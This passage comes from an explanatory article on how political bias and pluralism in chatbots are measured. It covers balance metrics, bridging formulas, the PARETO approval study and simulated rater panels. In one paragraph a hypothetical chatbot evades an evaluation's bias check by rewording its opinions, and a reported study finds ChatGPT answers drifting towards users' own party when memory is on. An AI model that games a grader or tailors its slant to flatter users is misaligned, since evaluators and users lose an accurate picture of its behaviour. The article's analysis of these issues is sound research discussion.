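Human studies are expensive, so the researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict each participant's ratings. They report an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking, but they replaced only one model's ratings at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven, so the rankings were bound to be similar. If all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation is only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh, would come first, so the predictions are not yet a good substitute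 for human ratings.

Later work has changed what the benchmark measures. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to present many perspectives in one answer, and it changes the grader's instructions to reward including a person's perspective rather than making that person feel represented. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, PluralEval, which collects opinions from online discussions and uses language models to judge which ones an answer expresses. Inclusion is easier to grade than whether people feel represented, but an answer can include a view and still annoy the people who hold it.

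### Two difficult chatbots

Two imaginary chatbots show what the three tests can miss. Chatbot E always presents both sides fairly and then recommends the left-wing policy. Chatbot F gives a fringe view as much space as the mainstream one. When asked whether women should have the vote, it writes three respectful paragraphs for each side.

| | Anthropic's paired prompts | OpenAI's evaluation | Overton benchmark |
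|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot E | Probably scores well | Loses marks if the recommendation reads as its own opinion | Depends on how people on the right react to the verdict |
| Chatbot F | Scores well | Loses few marks or none | Loses nothing and may gain |

E would do well on most of Anthropic's tasks because it engages with every request, never refuses and always acknowledges the other side. Its recommendations would be most obvious when users ask directly what it supports, since it would back the left-wing policy and reject the right-wing one. Even then, the two replies might pass because they are equally detailed. If each of the nine tasks has 150 pairs, E could fail every direct question, pass everything else and score 89%, the same as GPT-5 in 2025. If E also added its recommendation to essays users requested, it would undermine the conservative ones, and a strict grader should notice.

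OpenAI's test is the most likely to flag E, because it counts personal political opinions as a form of bias. But it wouldn't show that the opinions were always left-wing, and E might avoid being flagged by writing "the evidence favours" instead of "I favour". On the Overton benchmark, conservatives might give E a 4 for stating their case well or a 2 for rejecting it. A grader that checked only whether each view was included would give E full marks.

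Balance metrics should be reported with a direction score, because a chatbot can present both sides fairly and still conclude in favour of the same side every time. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes a test in which the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate. GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92%. OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Even so, a test based on paired essays could easily miss a preference this strong.

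None of the three tests handles F well. With paired prompts, F would score well if the topic were on the list, and a chatbot that put less effort into the case against women's suffrage would lose marks. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but the even-handedness score doesn't measure consensus, so topics with a consensus have to be excluded when the 150 topics are chosen. OpenAI penalises answers that omit legitimate perspectives but has no category for answers that give an illegitimate one too much room.

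On the Overton benchmark, including a view that nobody in the sample holds doesn't change F's score. If a few participants hold the view and form their own group, it counts as much as the majority view in the unweighted score, so F scores higher for including it. The gain is smaller in the weighted score, but there is still no penalty. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* warned that a badly defined set of reasonable views could lead to false balance.

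Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a claim of Overton pluralism also needs evidence that the perspectives in an answer are valid. A simple measure would be:

validity = viewpoints in the answer that people support / all viewpoints in the answer

Suppose an answer covers three of six reasonable viewpoints and adds three fringe ones. The additions leave its coverage at 0.5 but lower its validity from 1 to 0.5. Researchers could therefore use validity to detect the fringe views, as long as they set a sensible minimum for public support. Validity doesn't measure how much space each view gets, so an answer with one sentence on a fringe view would score the same as one with three paragraphs on it.

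F isn't always wrong, either. A student who has to play an opponent of women's suffrage in a classroom debate needs a good speech, and a chatbot that writes one isn't endorsing that view. The chatbot is at fault when someone only asks about women's suffrage and it presents the question as open.

### Companies grading their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote its own test, chose the grader and published results that reflected well on its products. They also had reasons to want good results. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its scores while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", and by then the government had made neutrality a condition of its AI contracts.

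Anthropic reported slightly higher scores for Gemini and Grok than for Claude, and it released its prompts and grading instructions so that others can repeat the test. OpenAI published only example questions and a simplified version of its grading instructions, which makes its result much harder to check.

A subtler problem is that the training and the test share an idea of what a good answer is. Anthropic rewards Claude during training for traits such as discussing politics objectively, then has Claude judge whether the replies are even-handed. OpenAI's grader applies standards from the same document that guides its models' behaviour. If a company's idea of fairness has a blind spot, its model will probably have it too, and the grader will probably miss it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains more broadly that Anthropic's system card for that model is mostly "Claude evaluating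 Claude", with little or no human supervision.

OpenAI's researchers told Axios that the public probably perceives more bias than they had measured (*OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, 2025). The survey by Westwood and colleagues supports this, since readers saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted. The public may be exaggerating the bias, or the grader may be too lenient, and a test without human raters can't distinguish between these explanations.

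Outside tests can also be hard to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI, an independent evaluator, put more than 3,100 questions to four leading chatbots and found that 90% of their answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". Because the 90% figure combines three kinds of failure, it doesn't necessarily refute the companies' figures. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, and an answer can fail on its sources without favouring anyone.

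The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) is more useful because it tested the effect of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which the companies' evaluations leave out. In the last days before the midterms, 160 Americans in five states asked ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. One grader from Anthropic and one from OpenAI rated the slant of each answer without knowing which setting had produced it. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

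The shift is small, and the results are preliminary. It was also hard to see, because ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers when asked for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. Anthropic's paired prompts can't detect this slant, because every request in that test comes from a user with no history.

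## Bridging metrics

A bridging metric relies on readers' judgments of an answer, whereas a balance metric usually relies on a grader that compares texts. The bridging score is high only if people on opposing sides each approve of the answer, but they don't have to agree about the dispute itself. For example, a supporter and an opponent of a carbon tax can both approve of an answer that explains their disagreement well.

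### Pol.is and Community Notes

The idea comes from online platforms built for large, divided groups. On Pol.is, people write short comments about a policy question and vote on one another's comments. The software groups people who tend to vote alike, then looks for comments that every group supports. According to Participedia's *Polis* (2023), the designers had the 2009–10 protests in Iran and Occupy Wall Street in mind, and they made the software open source in 2016 after requests from Taiwan's government. Taiwan had already used it to discuss how to regulate Uber.

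Community Notes lets users of the social network X attach notes to misleading posts. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Instead of using fixed groups, the system infers how raters differ in viewpoint from their past ratings, using a statistical method called matrix factorisation. It then scores each note only on the support that those differences don't explain.

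Researchers can score a chatbot's answer similarly, by asking people on each side whether they approve of it and combining the results.

### The lower rate and the product

For two groups, A and B, the simplest formulas are:

lower rate = the smaller of (share of A that approves, share of B that approves)

product = share of A that approves × share of B that approves

According to *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026), Pol.is uses the product. Remesh uses the lower rate, usually with groups that the organisers choose in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians. The United Nations has used Remesh for peacebuilding in Libya.

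The two formulas can rank answers differently. Suppose 90% of liberals and 50% of conservatives approve of one answer, and 65% of each group approve of another. The second answer scores higher when the score is the lower of the two approval rates, by 0.65 to 0.50. The first scores slightly higher when the rates are multiplied, by 0.45 to 0.42, because strong support from one group can offset weak support from the other.

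The product is the chance that two people, one picked at random from each group, both approve. When the groups differ in size, it can be highest when most of the larger group doesn't approve, which is a strange result to call bridging. Blair and colleagues imagine groups of 70 and 30 people, with 60 approvals in total. The lower rate is highest when 60% of each group approves (42 people and 18 people). The product is highest when 30 people in each group approve, since that gives 900 pairs of approvers from opposite groups instead of 756, but 40 of the 70 people in the larger group then don't approve. With two sides, the lower rate seems the safer choice.

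The product of the groups' approval rates also shrinks as the number of groups grows. If 75% of every group approves, the product is 0.56 with two groups and 0.32 with four, so products aren't comparable across disputes with different numbers of groups.

Pol.is adjusts each group's rate for small numbers of votes:

estimated approval = (votes in favour + 1) / (all votes + 2)

A group that hasn't voted counts as 0.5. If all three members of a tiny group vote against a comment, their rate is 1/5, and unanimous support from another group can't lift the product above 0.2. This is deliberate, and the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the formula as a defence against the "tyranny of the majority", since even one small group united in opposition can keep a comment's score low.

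### Maximum equal approval

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, applied bridging to chatbots. Stray proposes that a chatbot should answer a controversial question in a way that the same percentage of people on each side would approve of, and that this percentage should be as high as possible. People approve of an answer if they say it fairly includes their view. Stray calls this standard maximum equal approval and compares it to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

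The definition can be made precise with a chart on which each possible answer is a dot. Dots are further right the more the conservative side approves of the answer, and higher the more the liberal side approves. Answers on the diagonal from bottom left to top right have equal approval from both sides. Answers that argue the conservative case are at the lower right, and those that argue the liberal case are at the upper left. The top right corner is empty because no answer gets very high approval from both sides.

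The outer edge of the dots, which slopes down from upper left to lower right, is the Pareto frontier. An answer is on the frontier if no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. Maximum equal approval is the point where the frontier crosses the diagonal.

A real study plots only a few answers, and perhaps none falls exactly on the diagonal. Stray and colleagues therefore consider only the tested answers on the frontier and choose the one with the smallest gap between the two sides. Without the restriction to the frontier, the rule could choose a reply that insulted everyone equally, which would have a gap of 0 even though almost any other reply would do better with both sides.

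### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues tested the definition on their 20 disputes and called the dataset PARETO. For each dispute they took ten questions from Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly slanted in either direction. One was "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick each answered all 200 questions in about 150 words. GPT-5.4 wrote three more answers to each question: one for the policy, one against it, and a balanced one that condensed the other two into paragraphs of equal length and took no side. The five models produced 1,600 answers in total.

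The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans online. Each participant gave their own position on four of the disputes and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers assigned participants to sides by their position on each dispute, not by their party. The main approval score measures agreement with "I approve of this AI response", where "strongly disagree" counts as 0, "neither" as 0.5, "agree" as 0.75 and "strongly agree" as 1. A score of 0.68 is therefore an average rating, not the percentage of people who approved. Each answer had only about 19 readers across both sides, so the study can compare kinds of answers but not individual ones.

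The table applies the formulas to the average scores of four kinds of answers.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | Lower score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Both sides rated the balanced answers 0.08 higher than Grok's, so on these averages Grok isn't on the frontier. The gap alone doesn't show this difference, because the two sets of answers have the same small gap. The other three sets are on the frontier, and the balanced answers come closest to maximum equal approval because they have the smallest gap of the three. The lower of the two sides' ratings can't separate Grok from GPT's default answers, since it ignores the extra approval that GPT gets from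 the liberal side. The product of the two ratings does separate them.

Grok's small gap is also partly an effect of averaging, like chatbot B's in the ten-question example. When Stray and colleagues averaged the lower of the two sides' scores on each dispute, Grok got 0.56 and the balanced answers got 0.67. The lower of two scores equals their average minus half the gap, so Grok's typical gap on a single dispute must be about 0.09, compared with about 0.03 for the balanced answers. Grok did better with the liberal side on abortion and universal basic income and better with the conservative side on deportation and taxing the wealthy, so these gaps partly cancel in the average.

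The balanced answers also did best when each dispute was considered separately. They were on the frontier in 17 of the 20 disputes, while Grok's default answers were on it in one. The balanced answers came closest to maximum equal approval in 12 disputes, and no other kind of answer came closest in more than three.

For every dispute, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, and the best answers on hate speech and school vouchers reached 0.70. Stray and colleagues describe these as "high rates of approval". But 0.60 is closer to "neither agree nor disagree" than to "agree", so on the hardest disputes, such as abortion and healthcare, it would be fairer to say that both sides found the best answers tolerable.

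On average, the default answers from every model except Grok did better with the liberal side, which matches what Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found when they asked readers about slant. But on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most default answers did better with the conservative side.

### What balance costs

Each side preferred answers that argued its own case. The conservative side rated the conservative answers 0.74 and the balanced ones 0.68, and the liberal side rated the liberal answers 0.75 and the balanced ones 0.69. The difference of 0.06 on each side is about a quarter of a step on the five-point scale. Agreement that an answer was fair was no more than 2% lower for the balanced answers. Compared with GPT's default answers, the balanced ones scored 0.08 higher with the conservative side and only 0.03 lower with the liberal side.

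Balance reduced approval much more on some disputes. Balanced answers on abortion lost 26% with the conservative side, and balanced answers on moving money from the police to social services lost 14% with the liberal side. Stray and colleagues conclude that these participants disapproved of including the other side at all, since every balanced answer gave each side a paragraph. That is plausible for someone who believes that abortion kills a child. Weak arguments are probably not the main cause, because the abortion loss is measured from GPT's full case against abortion, which opponents evidently liked, though that case may have lost some of its force when condensed to a paragraph.

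The researchers suggest that partisan users would accept a balanced chatbot because, on average, they rate its answers only slightly lower than answers that favor their side. Participants who approved of an answer also tended to say they would use the AI again. But participants never had to choose between a balanced chatbot and one that agreed with them, and a small difference in ratings could still matter to someone who makes that choice every day.

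### Slanted questions and mixed opinions

Answers to emotionally or politically charged questions got lower approval than answers to neutral ones. Stray and colleagues take this as a reason to test chatbots on questions people actually ask instead of carefully neutral survey items. The answers may not account for the whole drop, because participants also saw the questions, which they hadn't written. An opponent of birthright citizenship who has just read an angry question in its favour may mark down any reply. Showing some participants the answer without the question would help separate the effect of the question from that of the answer.

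The study also tested whether the disputes all divide people along the same line. A statistical analysis of participants' positions found a main liberal–conservative line, but views on labour unions and the death penalty were almost independent of it. Most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions, even though each was asked about only four disputes.

The choice of groups matters for every formula in this section, because grouping people by party can make a one-sided answer look balanced. Suppose half of Democrats and half of Republicans support the death penalty, and an answer argues only for it. If all the supporters and none of the opponents approve of the answer, it has 50% approval in both parties and a gap of 0. When people are grouped by their position on the death penalty instead, approval is 100% among supporters and 0% among opponents, so the lower rate is 0.

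### Does hedging buy approval?

The balanced answers, which present both sides and give no verdict, bridged best, so at least one form of hedging seems to help. Participants who liked them praised their balanced presentation in 66% of cases, compared with 29% for default answers. They praised balanced answers less often than default answers for clarity (72% against 82%) and for taking a reasoned position (9% against 20%).

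However, the balanced answers also made concrete arguments, and the study didn't separately test refusals, disclaimers or vague replies. A vague reply might win approval because each side can read its own view into it. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on policy proposals.

They call a proposal ambiguous if people disagree about what it would allow in specific cases. For each case they calculate:

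disagreement = 4 × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the average verdict, from 0 (the proposal rules the case out) to 1 (the proposal allows it). Disagreement is 0 if everyone gives the same clear verdict, 0.36 if 90% say the proposal allows the case and 10% say it doesn't, and 1 if people are evenly split. A proposal's ambiguity is its average disagreement over all cases. For the main analysis, language models invented the cases and rated them.

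Dong and colleagues then compared proposals' ambiguity with their bridging scores, measured as the lower of two groups' approval rates, in four Pol.is discussions. One was about Uber in Taiwan, and three were about climate policy in Austria. Ambiguity had no stable positive link with bridging in any of them. In the energy discussion, more ambiguous proposals scored somewhat lower on bridging.

The study also used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements of common ground for small groups. In groups that began with people on both sides, more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more neutral or mildly favourable ones, while the share of people who disagreed barely changed. Ambiguity seems to have weakened supporters' agreement without persuading opponents.

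This evidence counts against a large benefit from ambiguity, but a modest one could have gone unnoticed. The simulated ambiguity scores had a correlation of 0.48 with human scores in the only check against people, which covered 20 university speech rules. If the simulated scores are that noisy on Pol.is too, a true correlation of 0.3 between ambiguity and bridging would show up as about 0.14. That is too small to distinguish reliably from chance, even in the largest of the four discussions, which had 133 proposals.

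The finding also applies only partly to chatbots. A Pol.is voter decides whether to support a proposal, while someone who reads a chatbot's answer may only want a fair account of the dispute. A two-sided answer can also be unambiguous if it states exactly what each side wants and why. The Pol.is results are more relevant to replies that only call the issue complex, and they give some reason to doubt that such replies bridge well. A direct test would have people on both sides rate a concrete two-sided answer and a vague one to the same question.

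### Panels of simulated raters

Human studies are slow and expensive, so some developers ask language models to play the people on each side. The developer willjgriff, in *LLM Pluralism Evaluation*, gave a model six roles in three opposing pairs: libertarian and collectivist, nationalist and globalist, and technology optimist and sceptic. Each simulated rater scored chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 for how reasonable they seemed from its point of view. The bridging score is:

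bridging score = average rating − λ × standard deviation of the ratings

The number λ sets the penalty for disagreement. With λ = 0.5, an answer scores 3 if all six raters give it a 3. If three raters give it a 5 and three give it a 1, the average is still 3, but the standard deviation is 2, so the answer scores 2.

This formula has a flaw that the lower rate and the product don't share. If five raters give an answer a 3 and a sixth raises their rating from 3 to 5, the average rises from 3 to 3.33, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.75, so the bridging score falls from 3 to 2.96 even though no rater lowered their rating.

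In the larger of the project's runs, six chatbots answered 36 questions and got scores too close together to rank. The globalist rater gave consistently high scores, and the libertarian gave the lowest. willjgriff takes this as evidence of a progressive lean, but the libertarian's instructions required a 1 or 2 for any answer that promoted redistribution or state control. The choice of rater model mattered more than the wording of the roles. When Llama played the raters instead of Mistral, most of the roles gave nearly every answer a 4 or 5. willjgriff also dropped two other roles because the religious rater scored almost everything low and the secular one scored almost everything high.

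The highest-scoring answers tended not to open with "yes" or "no" and described the other side's concern in words that side might use. This fits the PARETO result. However, the developer had told the chatbots not to hedge excessively, so the project provides little evidence about heavier hedging.

The project checked its simulated raters against a small human sample. At the time of the write-up, 74 people had given 656 ratings, and willjgriff used 572 of them. People's ratings correlated positively with those of the matching simulated rater in all six groups, from 0.08 for technology optimists to 0.47 for libertarians, with an average of 0.28. Simulated libertarians gave an average rating of 2.24, while real ones gave 3.49, so the panel exaggerates how divided people are. The simulated globalist gave the highest ratings on the panel, averaging 4.15. Only three human groups have averages that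 can be compared directly with the claimed lean, and among these the globalists gave the lowest ratings, averaging 3.20, compared with 3.38 for nationalists and 3.49 for libertarians. There were only five real globalists, but their ratings hardly support the project's claim that human ratings confirm the progressive lean.

A panel like this could help a developer discard obviously one-sided drafts, but it can't yet show that real people on both sides would approve of an answer. The same caution applies to the predicted ratings that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried in their Overton benchmark. Stray and colleagues also propose simulated participants, but want to validate them against the PARETO ratings first.

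### Objections and replies

A chatbot that seeks approval from both sides may create false balance by treating a bad argument as equal to a good one. PARETO participants strongly disliked only 4% of the balanced answers they read, and about a tenth of their complaints about those disliked answers mentioned false balance. But an answer can be popular and still give a bad argument too much respect.

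Stray replies that the approach rests on people's equal dignity and doesn't assume that their views are equally good. A chatbot needn't bring up the flat-earth theory whenever someone asks about the planet's shape, but it should address the theory's best arguments if the user believes it. Stray and colleagues would give a hearing to any position that enough people hold, with some exceptions, such as incitement to violence. They add that people excluded from democratic debate may turn against democracy.

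This is a good reply for contested value questions, and approval ratings can reveal a problem that balance metrics miss. Chatbot F writes three respectful paragraphs against votes for women, and most people in an ordinary sample would probably disapprove. But if researchers made opponents of women's suffrage one of the two sides, F would need their approval to score well. Avoiding false balance therefore depends on which sides researchers choose, because the formula can't prevent it.

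People may also approve of an answer that is pleasing but wrong. Stray and colleagues expect the opposing side to object to misleading claims, which would push answers towards accuracy. They cite evidence that partisan motives can help crowds check facts, but acknowledge that nobody has tested whether maximum equal approval has this effect. This check is most likely to work when an error helps one side and the other side notices, and it fails when both sides believe the same error. Suppose crime has fallen but most people on both sides think it has risen. An answer that corrects them may lose approval on both sides, so the metric would reward leaving the mistake uncorrected. Researchers should therefore check the facts separately and compare approval only among answers that pass.

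The choice of groups affects every bridging score, as The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges about its own formula. Blair and colleagues object that Pol.is and Remesh each rely on one fixed division of the participants, which may miss others that matter. Their alternative divides people many times, once for each comment:

bridging score of a comment = average, over all comments, of how well it bridges the people who approve of each one and the people who don't

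In tests on Pol.is data and French election votes, scores of this kind were much less sensitive to missing votes than the Pol.is method. But averaging across divisions can hide the most important one. Suppose everyone on one side of the abortion debate approves of an answer, nobody on the other side does, and the sides are equal in size. The lower of the two groups' approval rates is 0 when researchers divide people by their view of abortion, but about 0.5 when they divide them by an unrelated opinion. With one division by view of abortion and 19 by unrelated opinions, the average is 0.475, close to the score for an unrelated division alone. This matters less on Pol.is, where all the comments concern one topic. For chatbots, grouping people by their position on the question itself, as PARETO does, seems the better default.

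Two positions may still be too few. PARETO groups people who would allow abortion in most cases with those who would allow it in all cases. For disputes with several positions, Stray and colleagues suggest a clustering method that guarantees representation to any sufficiently like-minded group above a certain size. With five sides, the group must be at least a fifth of the population.

That threshold is a problem for small minorities. Stray thinks three to five sides may be the practical limit, so a group with 10% of the population would have no guarantee of being heard. But a group that does count as a side has as much influence as a much larger one. Stray and colleagues use this to answer the objection that equal treatment preserves existing inequalities of power, since less powerful groups are often smaller. They also argue that favouring the weaker side would drive the other side away,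 and that people often disagree about which side is weaker.

Bridging metrics can miss the views of a minority that is the subject of a dispute but makes up little of either side. Few people on either side of the dispute over transgender athletes are transgender, so an answer could reach maximum equal approval even if most transgender people found it demeaning, and the published score wouldn't show this. Researchers could report approval separately among the people a policy affects most, but they would have to recruit them deliberately because a general sample includes too few.
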